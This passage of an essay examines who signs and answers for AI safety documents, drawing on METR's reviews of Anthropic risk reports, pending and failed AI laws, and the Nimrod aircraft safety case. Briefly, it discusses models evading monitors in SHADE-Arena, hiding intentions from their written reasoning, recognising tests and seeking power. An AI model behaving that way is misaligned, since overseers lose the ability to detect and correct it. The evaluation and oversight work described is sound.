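
Some of the answers gave METR information that readers could not have worked out from the public report. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of these and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted to methodological problems in SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task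 without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

A question can also expose a mistake in an earlier answer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. The first answer may still have been honest,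 since whoever gave it may not have known about the problem.

METR gave up some independence in exchange for access. Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 review, and METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained. METR says the withheld information did not affect its main conclusions, but readers cannot verify this. METR negotiated more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such reviews also depend on an invitation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

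The table sorts the main objections by what the reviewers needed.

| Reviewer and objection | What the reviewer needed | Must someone reach an author? |
|---|---|---|
| Simula: outsiders cannot reproduce benchmark results | The method, and access to the same settings | No |
| Simula: safety regressions appear under a reassuring headline | Data already in the card, plus the underlying rates | No |
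| Simula: Anthropic stopped disclosing some details of its training data | The reasoning behind the decision | Yes, unless Anthropic publishes it |
| Barrett and colleagues: "severe harm" has no definition | The reasoning behind the claim | Yes, unless DeepMind adds a definition |
| Barrett and colleagues: DeepMind may not have used the case to decide on deployment | A conversation with someone involved in the decision | Yes |
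| METR: the scan of training tasks may have missed incentives to seek power | Data on the scan and its failures | No, although METR got the data by asking |
| METR: the model may recognise tests | Data from new experiments | No |

### If all the evidence were open

The objections that needed only data or a method point to a serious argument against naming authors. If a company publishes its data and methods, anyone can check a claim regardless of who wrote it. The confidence interval for the invented trial of task X is the same whether a professor or an intern calculated it. Readers might even accept a weak argument because a famous researcher made it. If an author has an explanation that matters, the company should put it in the document instead of giving it only to people who ask.

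METR's experience supports that last point. Anthropic had reported little confidence in the results of its test of rare, deliberate sabotage because the test had failed to bring out Opus 4.6's full ability, and it had left out the score. It told METR privately that the score was low, and METR accepted this. Once Anthropic had added information to the revised report, METR could remove the issue from its review, and other readers no longer needed to ask Anthropic about it privately.

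Companies will not publish everything. METR saw confidential details of how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and concluded that the changes were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behaviour was not strong evidence that the newer one would behave well. The public cannot check that conclusion. Naming the person in charge of training would not change this, because that person would probably have to refuse requests for the details, so a trusted reviewer with access to the data is more useful here.

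Claims based on expert judgement are harder for outsiders to challenge, because the evidence is what particular people think. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It relied mainly on their answers to rule out the ability to automate AI research, and wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that none of them thought the model met the threshold, although five had initially answered differently. Three of the five had thought such a replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model.

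In its March review, METR wrongly repeated that all five people had changed their answers. By the time of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had disclosed that one of the five never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic thought this person had been "clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR asked for the result to be described as 15 negative answers and one missing.

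Publishing an anonymous table of the 16 answers before and after the follow-up would have exposed the miscount. Publishing the questionnaire would have revealed a bigger problem. The lowest estimate employees could give was "<50%", so all 16 could have given negative answers while putting the chance at 40%. Employees also read in the survey's opening line that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, which might have influenced them.

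But a table could not show why the other four changed their minds. They might have misread the question, or they might have found it awkward to stick to their answers when a colleague messaged them directly. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. To learn more, it would have had to read the messages or talk to the four employees. It would also have had to question whoever decided that the fifth had answered a different question. A reviewer needs to know who these people are to do this, but the public does not need to know.

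The survey mattered less to METR's conclusion than other evidence did. In the executive summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the Risk Report. It based its agreement that the risk was very low on its own test results and on the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. Anyone could cite that evidence without knowing who had answered the survey.

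METR got further than the other reviewers, and it clearly benefited from being able to reach people who knew the answers, at a company that had agreed to reply. Published names do not explain the difference. METR does not name the Anthropic employees who answered its questions. DeepMind's safety case had named authors, but many of its reviewers' questions went unanswered even though they had been in touch with one of them. The three reviews differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one arrangement.

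### A team that has to reply

Most outsiders have no such agreement. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a procedure that would be open to anyone. They reviewed 68 papers about the reporting of AI evaluations, and one problem they identified was that outside findings may lead nowhere if it is unclear where to send them or what happens next. Their main proposal is the EvalCard, a short standard summary of how a developer tested a model and what it found. With each card, the developer would also provide a way to challenge its claims:

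1. The card links to a form for submitting a challenge.
2. It identifies the team responsible for responding.
3. The developer publishes the criteria it will use to review challenges, with timelines for responses and decisions.
4. If the developer confirms a problem, it corrects the card or does further testing.

Suppose a statistician used the form to object that a trial of 80 people cannot support the claim "no significant help with task X". The team would have to reply by a deadline and judge the objection by criteria the statistician could read. It might add the confidence interval to the card or explain why it thought the sentence should stand. If the statistician wrote to a general support address instead, the team would not be committed to a deadline or criteria.

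Dhar and colleagues have not tested whether this works. Their case studies look at what information can be recovered from existing reports on three models, not at how developers handle complaints. The developer would also be judging challenges to its own claims. In Bovens's terms, outsiders could ask questions and pass judgement, but a poor answer might have no consequences. Publishing the challenges and replies would at least let readers see which objections the team had dismissed.

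Unlike a named person, a responsible team outlasts any one employee, as the offices in Anthropic's policy do, and it can send statistics questions to a statistician and chemistry questions to a chemist. If the company gives it authority over the card, it can also correct mistakes that the analyst who made them may have no power to fix. Barrett and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend that the organisation "should act as author" of a safety case, in a culture that does not assign blame. Their own paper, however, lists who did which part of the work, and each of them accepts responsibility for their own contributions.

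A person can offer first-hand knowledge. Whoever followed up with the five survey respondents may remember the wording of the question and whether anyone sounded reluctant. A team would have to get that account from the employee and pass it on, probably in language that several people had approved, and the doubts might be edited out. An individual can also say "I disagreed with this", which a team speaking for the company is unlikely to do. Readers can look into one person's qualifications and interests much more easily than those of a team with changing members.

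A company could combine team and individual accountability by making a team responsible for replies, keeping an internal record of who made each judgement, and letting a reviewer speak to that person when a written answer isn't enough. METR tried something similar in the 2025 pilot when it asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether they would answer the same way. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

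## What AI laws and bills ask people to sign

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves who approves their safety documents. Legislators can instead decide which documents need a signature, what the signatory must assert and who is liable if the assertion is false.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a detailed bill covering companies that train the most powerful AI models, would require signatures on several documents, but none of the signatories would work for the developer.

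A developer's duties depend on its size, and larger developers also have all the duties of smaller ones. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" one, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

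### The developer's own report

Section 4(d) would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report, the bill's nearest equivalent to a system card, would cover the model's intended uses, each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results, and how far outsiders took part. It would also have to give individuals a way to communicate with the developer, for which a support page would probably be enough. Nobody would have to sign the report, and it would not have to name its drafters or approver, so the invented sentence about task X could appear in it unchanged.

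The bill prohibits a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in this report about any of the required subjects. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The company pays the fine, which is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

"Knowingly" is hard to apply to a team. Suppose the analyst on the invented trial knew that the data were compatible with a 27-point gain, but the drafter did not, and wrote "no significant help". American courts have disagreed about whether a company can be treated as knowing everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add the employees' knowledge together. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals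 court refused to let the government use this method to prove that a company had knowingly submitted false claims. The bill does not settle the question. If one person had to sign the report, a court could at least start with what that person knew.

Individuals could still be punished under an existing federal statute, which makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully about something material in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The statute could apply to an employee who lied in a report to the Commerce Department, whether or not the employee signed the report.

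The bill does require large developers to submit an annual disclosure statement with the names and contact details of three people to the Under Secretary for AI Security, an official at the Commerce Department. One of them would be responsible for receiving inquiries. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers but not the contact details. A regulator would have someone to ask, but that person need not have worked on the report or approved it.

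### The auditor's signature

Section 4(c) requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor each year to check whether they complied with their own published safety framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The audit report must list the personnel involved and any conflicts of interest they have, and it must include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

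The list would not show who examined what. It is also not entirely clear whether "personnel involved" includes the developer's employees who answered questions, though the more natural reading is the auditor's own staff. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has designated senior people to implement its framework and given them enough authority, but the report need not name those people.

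The lead auditor's certification is fairly narrow. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a trial of at least 80 people before making any claim about task X. The auditor can confirm that 80 people took part and honestly sign, even if 80 is far too few to support the claim. Federal minimum requirements for frameworks would limit this problem, but the bill has not passed, so the Under Secretary has not yet written them.

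Developers would publish the audit report and could redact it for reasons that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but not personal privacy. A developer that wanted to remove the auditors' names would need another permitted reason, such as compliance with a different law. The fines in section 4 apply to developers, so an auditor who signed carelessly would face no penalty under the bill itself.

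### What a licensed verifier certifies

Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows them. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than a factual claim, such as whether 80 people took part in a trial.

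The verifier would report at least every six months. Under section 5(f), its "lead assessment partner or equivalent responsible official" has to sign each report and certify that:

- the report is accurate and omits nothing material;
- the organisation was qualified to do the assessment;
- it has no conflicts of interest, as defined in regulations;
- the assessment complied with the regulations.

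Only the first of these concerns the report's contents. It is strict, because the bill does not limit it to what the partner knows. A partner who relied on a mistaken answer from the developer, like the one Anthropic corrected during METR's 2025 pilot review, could honestly certify an inaccurate report. The certification would be false, but it would not break the bill's separate ban, which covers only *knowing* misrepresentations and omissions.

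The partner comes close to being a guarantor. A verifier may give part of an assessment to a specialist subcontractor, but it remains fully responsible for the result, including the certifications. If a biosecurity laboratory ran the trial on task X, the partner would still have to certify the report that relied on it. A sensible partner would want to see the laboratory's data, or at least a signed statement from whoever ran the trial, though the bill does not require that statement.

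After each report, the bill sets out a short exchange:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer describes in writing how it has responded, or will respond, to the recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The lead partner signs this too.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary, along with the lead partner's name, business address, email address and telephone number.

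The signed opinion gives the verifier's "professional judgment", so the partner does not have to present a prediction about safety as fact. The Under Secretary would also know whom to contact about it. Nobody at the developer has to sign the description of corrections, although the verifier's opinion depends on it.

If a verifier decides that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. This duty is stronger than Anthropic's practice of dating corrections in a changelog, because it covers mistakes and also conclusions that later events have made outdated.

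The public might not learn who signed, because the published version of a verifier's report may omit personal information where reasonably necessary to protect privacy. The Under Secretary could see the full version and review a redaction that an official considered too broad.

### Who pays if the verifier is wrong

The bill sets no fine for a verifier that lies, but it would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier that breaks its obligations. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient correction and been ignored. It could therefore lose its business without having been dishonest, which gives it a strong reason to look for problems. However, the penalty falls on the organisation, and the partner who signed could move to another verifier.

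The FRONTIER Act also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. People who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of it. The bill does not specify whether this immunity extends to the partner personally. A practical argument for the protection is that few firms could survive paying for a catastrophe, which the bill defines as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But an injured person may have no claim against a verifier that approved a model carelessly.

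The bill's only prison sentence, up to ten years, is for wilfully violating a government emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, or getting someone else to violate it. The bill creates no comparable personal penalty for an executive who approved a false safety report.

### The bill's prospects

Six House members, three from each party, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could form part of a larger package ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

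Democrats won majorities in both chambers that November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The changes they describe concern state laws, incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan released a summary of the revision on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The reported changes do not show whether the revised bill would keep the signatures.

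If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. It may also face a competing bill. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership that month, is drafting one on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### An executive's signature in California

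California came close to requiring a senior executive at some AI developers to sign for the company's compliance. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to companies training very expensive models. Under the versions that legislators debated that summer, the developer would have had to certify to a new state office each year that it had complied with the law. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury.

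Opponents warned that people could go to prison for misjudging what a model might do. Wiener replied that perjury covered only deliberate lies to the government. He was largely right. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, and the maximum sentence is four years. But the state's penal code also treats an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true as if the person knew it was false. An officer who signed "we complied" without checking might therefore have been at more risk than Wiener suggested. The officer could have guarded against this by investigating before signing or by qualifying the statement.

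In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury clause and left the bill with no criminal penalties. They also dropped the planned state office, so the statement would go to the Attorney General. The bill still required a signature and relied on civil penalties for enforcement.

The final bill was unusually specific about what the statement should contain. The company had to assess the critical harms its model might cause or enable, and the risk that its safety protocol would fail to prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and contact details for any third parties relied on. The Attorney General could have compared this account with the company's records. If an officer had vouched for a trial of task X after reading only the summary, the Attorney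 General could have asked why.

SB 1047 also required an annual audit signed by the lead auditor, in almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act. Unlike that act, it allowed civil penalties against an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something material. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence of what he thought about the signature requirement.

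### The state laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which has no equivalent of the officer's statement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report has to include a way to contact the developer but doesn't need a signature.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. This approach relies on the government's ability to check whether a claim is true rather than on any individual vouching for a document, and the report argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

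SB 53 is easier to apply when knowledge is divided among a team. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk without requiring proof that the developer knew they were false, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the person who drafted the invented sentence never consulted the analyst, the state could argue that the company acted unreasonably, without finding one person who knew everything. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

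New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it didn't require them to sign anything. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, and its disclosure duties and fines still fall on the developer. The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

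The FRONTIER Act's sponsors regard both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to their bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists all three as targets of the clause limiting state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk, so a state probably couldn't revive the officer's statement from SB 1047. Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws stand, so a state could try again if a signature counted as stronger protection.

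### The European declaration and code

The European Union's AI Act requires a personal signature, but mainly for products other than frontier models. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider has to draw up an EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must include a statement that the system conforms to the act, any technical standards relied on, and the name and function of the person who signed it, and on whose behalf they signed.

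The declaration must also state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". The person who signs it acts on the company's behalf, and the AI Act's fines fall on the provider. Authorities can ask for a copy, and for many systems the provider must also put one in a largely public EU database. Outsiders may therefore learn who signed, but not what that person checked. The duty has not yet taken effect, because the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, after a delay that the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

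General-purpose models, including those behind Claude and ChatGPT, come under different provisions. Their providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. The Code's "signatories" are companies. For the most capable models, they commit to dividing responsibility for serious risks among four functions:

- Oversight, for example by a risk committee of the board.
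- Ownership of the risks, by executives who may pass duties on to the heads of research or products.
- Support and monitoring, by someone such as a chief risk officer who does not also run the core business.
- Assurance, for example by the head of internal audit.

With this division, a regulator knows better whom to question than it would from a single name on a declaration. The regulator could ask the risk owner why a model went ahead, and the chief risk officer whether anyone warned against it. The division also makes it harder for the person who wants a release to be the only judge of its safety. But the Code assigns responsibilities within a company, and a reader of the company's safety documentation may never see the names. The Code also doesn't require the four people to sign a finding about a particular model. If a provider breaks the underlying rules, the European Commission can fine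 the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

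The signatories are well known and signed in public, so anyone can identify them. But they signed promises about how their companies will behave, and a promise to appoint an auditor can only be broken later. By contrast, someone who certifies that a trial showed no significant help with task X can be wrong on the day they sign, and an outsider with the data could prove it. Even if all six companies kept every promise in the accord, the signatures would provide no evidence that any existing model was safe.

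The force of a leader's personal promise also depends on whether that leader still runs the company. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, less than two months after the signing, and returned 11 days later. A successor would have inherited the company's commitments in good faith, but could have felt less bound by someone else's signature. The accord has no penalty for a successor who breaks it.

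| Document | Who signs | What the signature asserts | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act transparency report | Nobody | Nothing | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The lead auditor | The audit's results are as reported | The bill sets none for the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act verifier's report | The lead assessment partner or equivalent official | The report is accurate and complete, and the verifier was qualified, free of conflicts and followed the rules | The verifier, which can lose its licence |
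| SB 1047 certification, before August 2024 | The chief technology officer or someone more senior | The developer complied with the law | The officer, if guilty of perjury |
| SB 1047 statement, final version | The same | The developer complied, with an account of how the officer checked | The developer, through civil penalties |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act transparency reports | No signature required | Nothing | The developer |
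| EU declaration of conformity | A named person, on the provider's behalf | The system conforms to the AI Act | The provider |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | It will follow the Code, including the division of responsibility | The provider, for breaking the underlying rules |
| White House accord | Company leaders | Their companies will adopt certain controls | Nobody, in law |

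## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier crew saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

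The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod fleet from the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the accident at the Defence Secretary's request, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Three organisations had worked on the document, and two of them signed off work they had not properly read.

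The Nimrod carried hot air from its engines through a pipe called the cross-feed duct, which could reach about 400 degrees. Part of the duct ran through an enclosed bay beside a fuel tank. Most probably, fuel overflowed through a valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft, seeped into the bay and ignited on the duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the valve and the duct were both working as designed. The crew had flown the aircraft correctly and the mechanics had maintained it correctly, so more care on the day would not have prevented the fire. The flaw was in the design, and since September 2002 military regulations had required a safety case to find such flaws.

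### Three organisations and two signatures

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave describes each organisation's role. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases, which were meant to identify the hazards and assess the risk from each. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The ministry's Nimrod project team was the customer. It accepted BAE's work and then carried out the third phase itself, deciding what to do about the remaining hazards.

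BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning not assigned a level of risk. Some hazards had both labels, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of "further work".

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task and that the other parties could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards were still open or unclassified. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

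A careful reading of BAE's reports would probably have corrected the false impression, but QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. It had never clarified its role as independent adviser, and it sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the task without enough supervision. It did not read the reports carefully either, and it failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, although its own plan required one.

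In the third phase, the project team classified the fire risk from the duct as "Tolerable". It had a further warning during this period, in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a wake-up call.

Each organisation could point to somebody else's check. The project team had the manufacturer's assurance and the independent adviser's signature. QinetiQ had a presentation by the company that knew the aircraft best. BAE could say that its customer and an outside expert had accepted the work. Three reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten will all miss the same flaw only once in a thousand if they work independently, but once in ten if the second and third simply trust the first.

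"Signed off" could mean anything from doing a full technical check to attending the meeting, so the signatures might have been more useful if each signatory had been required to write down what they had done. Anyone at QinetiQ who signed a statement such as "I have read the reports and checked how BAE classified each hazard" would have known it was false.

### Errors in the safety case

The Military Aviation Authority describes several errors in the safety case. People who worked on the aircraft could have corrected most of them without special analysis.

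| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither | Anyone who inspected the bay |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply an extra air conditioning system | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Maintenance staff |
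| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had about one a fortnight by 2006 | Maintenance staff, from their own records |
| No mention of fuel from the overflow valve reaching the bay | Fuel was known to escape from the valve and re-enter the aircraft further back | Anyone who reviewed reports from earlier flights |

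The first error was especially damaging because a reader who believed the bay had fire suppression had less reason to ask how likely a fire was.

None of the engineers or other personnel at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. It would have been hard for them to consult anyway, because the full version was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

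Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". He thought a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, had undermined the work from the start and led the people involved to treat it as paperwork. He accused the project team of having "outsourced its thinking".

More auditing of the usual kind might not have helped. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at process and neglect substance. He found the same complaint in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The yearly procedural review in Anthropic's policy has a similar limit.

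### The decision to name people

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people as well as the three organisations. He named them in the review but identified them only by job title in the executive summary. Three were managers at BAE, three belonged to the project team and two worked for QinetiQ. Between 1999 and 2004, the other two had run the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported equipment across the armed forces.

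This was an unusual step, and Blackburn, in the *Spectator* comment *A report that must inaugurate reform*, took it as a sign of how damning the findings were. Civil air accident investigators work under international rules that exclude apportioning blame, so that witnesses will speak more freely. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference, listed in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by contrast included assessing "where responsibility lies for any failures".

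He answered that question by naming individuals as well as organisations. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, an entry in an aviation safety reference site, quotes his test for naming a person. He had to think it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest", and the person's conduct had to have fallen well below what others could reasonably expect of someone with their rank, role and responsibilities. That standard is similar to Thompson's, and the result was very different from the report on the 11 September attacks.

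Haddon-Cave did not think individuals alone explained the accident. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, he warned that it is easy to blame the person holding the screwdriver and neglect the organisation behind them. He criticised the two logistics chiefs because they had presided over cuts and reorganisations that distracted people from airworthiness. The organisation had been trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

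At first, BAE said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ wanted time to study the report. BAE had some reason for caution, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it. But British and American air safety agencies had confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry, and the errors in the safety case do not depend on what started the fire. For example, the bay had no fire suppression system, whether or not fuel overflowed into it.

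*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a campaigner's website, complains that the people Haddon-Cave named had no right of reply. It defends four military officers: the logistics chiefs, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, and two members of the project team, George Baber and Michael Eagles. The writer objects that Haddon-Cave criticised Cowan for the 20% savings but praised Sir Michael Alcock, who was the RAF's chief engineer from 1991 to 1996, during three consecutive 28% cuts to the direct airworthiness budget. If those figures are right, and each cut applied to what remained after the previous one, the budget fell by about 63% in total.

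Another page on the site, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, accuses Haddon-Cave of dating the decline from 1998 and disregarding audits that had found problems earlier. The writer is openly partisan, but the objection could help Cowan and Pledger considerably. Haddon-Cave blamed them for a decline while they were in charge, and they would have inherited much of it if it had begun years before. The objection helps less for anyone who signed off BAE's work in 2004 without checking it, because they could have said that they had not read it even as budgets shrank.

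Haddon-Cave and a small team spent two years working out who had done what. Records of who held which job helped him assign responsibility after 14 people had died, although the names on the safety case had not made it more accurate.

### Duty holders

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how it managed airworthiness, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates all British military flying, began work the following April.

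Haddon-Cave had found safety decisions spread over so many committees that it was "difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what". The ministry responded by creating duty holders, who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. They sit at three levels, from the head of each armed service down to, typically, the commander of an air station. A duty holder has to show that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would take effort or money out of all proportion to the benefit. If they can't show this, they have to stop the flying or take the problem to a more senior duty holder.

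Each safety case also has a single owner at every stage. While the ministry is buying an aircraft, the official who answers for the whole programme owns the safety case. Before the aircraft enters service, ownership passes to a duty holder in the force that will fly it. If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each has its own safety case and owner, because an argument that covers test flights by specialist pilots may not cover ordinary crews in bad weather.

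Like the guarantor of a document, a duty holder still relies on evidence from other people, here engineers, contractors and test crews. But the duty holder is accountable for the flying rather than the text. The Nimrod project team could treat its task as complete once it had accepted the paperwork. A duty holder who accepts a weak safety case remains accountable for every flight that depends on it, and so has a reason to find out what is in it.

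The ministry did not follow all of Haddon-Cave's advice on safety cases. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe, but the ministry kept the old name. He also wanted the regulator to own them. The Military Aviation Authority instead gives ownership to the operator, and quotes Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. Cullen believed that the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety. A regulator that owned a safety case would also have to judge its own work. The authority did adopt Haddon-Cave's advice that operators be involved from early in an aircraft's development.

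Opinions of the reform differ even within the ministry. DE&S, the body that buys and supports military equipment, credits the review with a stronger and more accountable safety culture, but it is not a neutral judge because it took over the work of the Defence Logistics Organisation in 2007. The Military Aviation Authority was more critical. It found in its audits that people poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, and that many safety cases were just collections of evidence, with no argument connecting them to the claim of safety. The Authority commissioned research into the problem, received a report in October 2016 and used the recommendations to revise its rules.

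By then duty holders had existed for several years, so making one person accountable had evidently not been enough to produce good safety cases. To find out whether it made flying safer, one would at least have to compare accident rates before and after the reform, allowing for changes in the aircraft and in how the armed forces used them.

### Clinical safety officers

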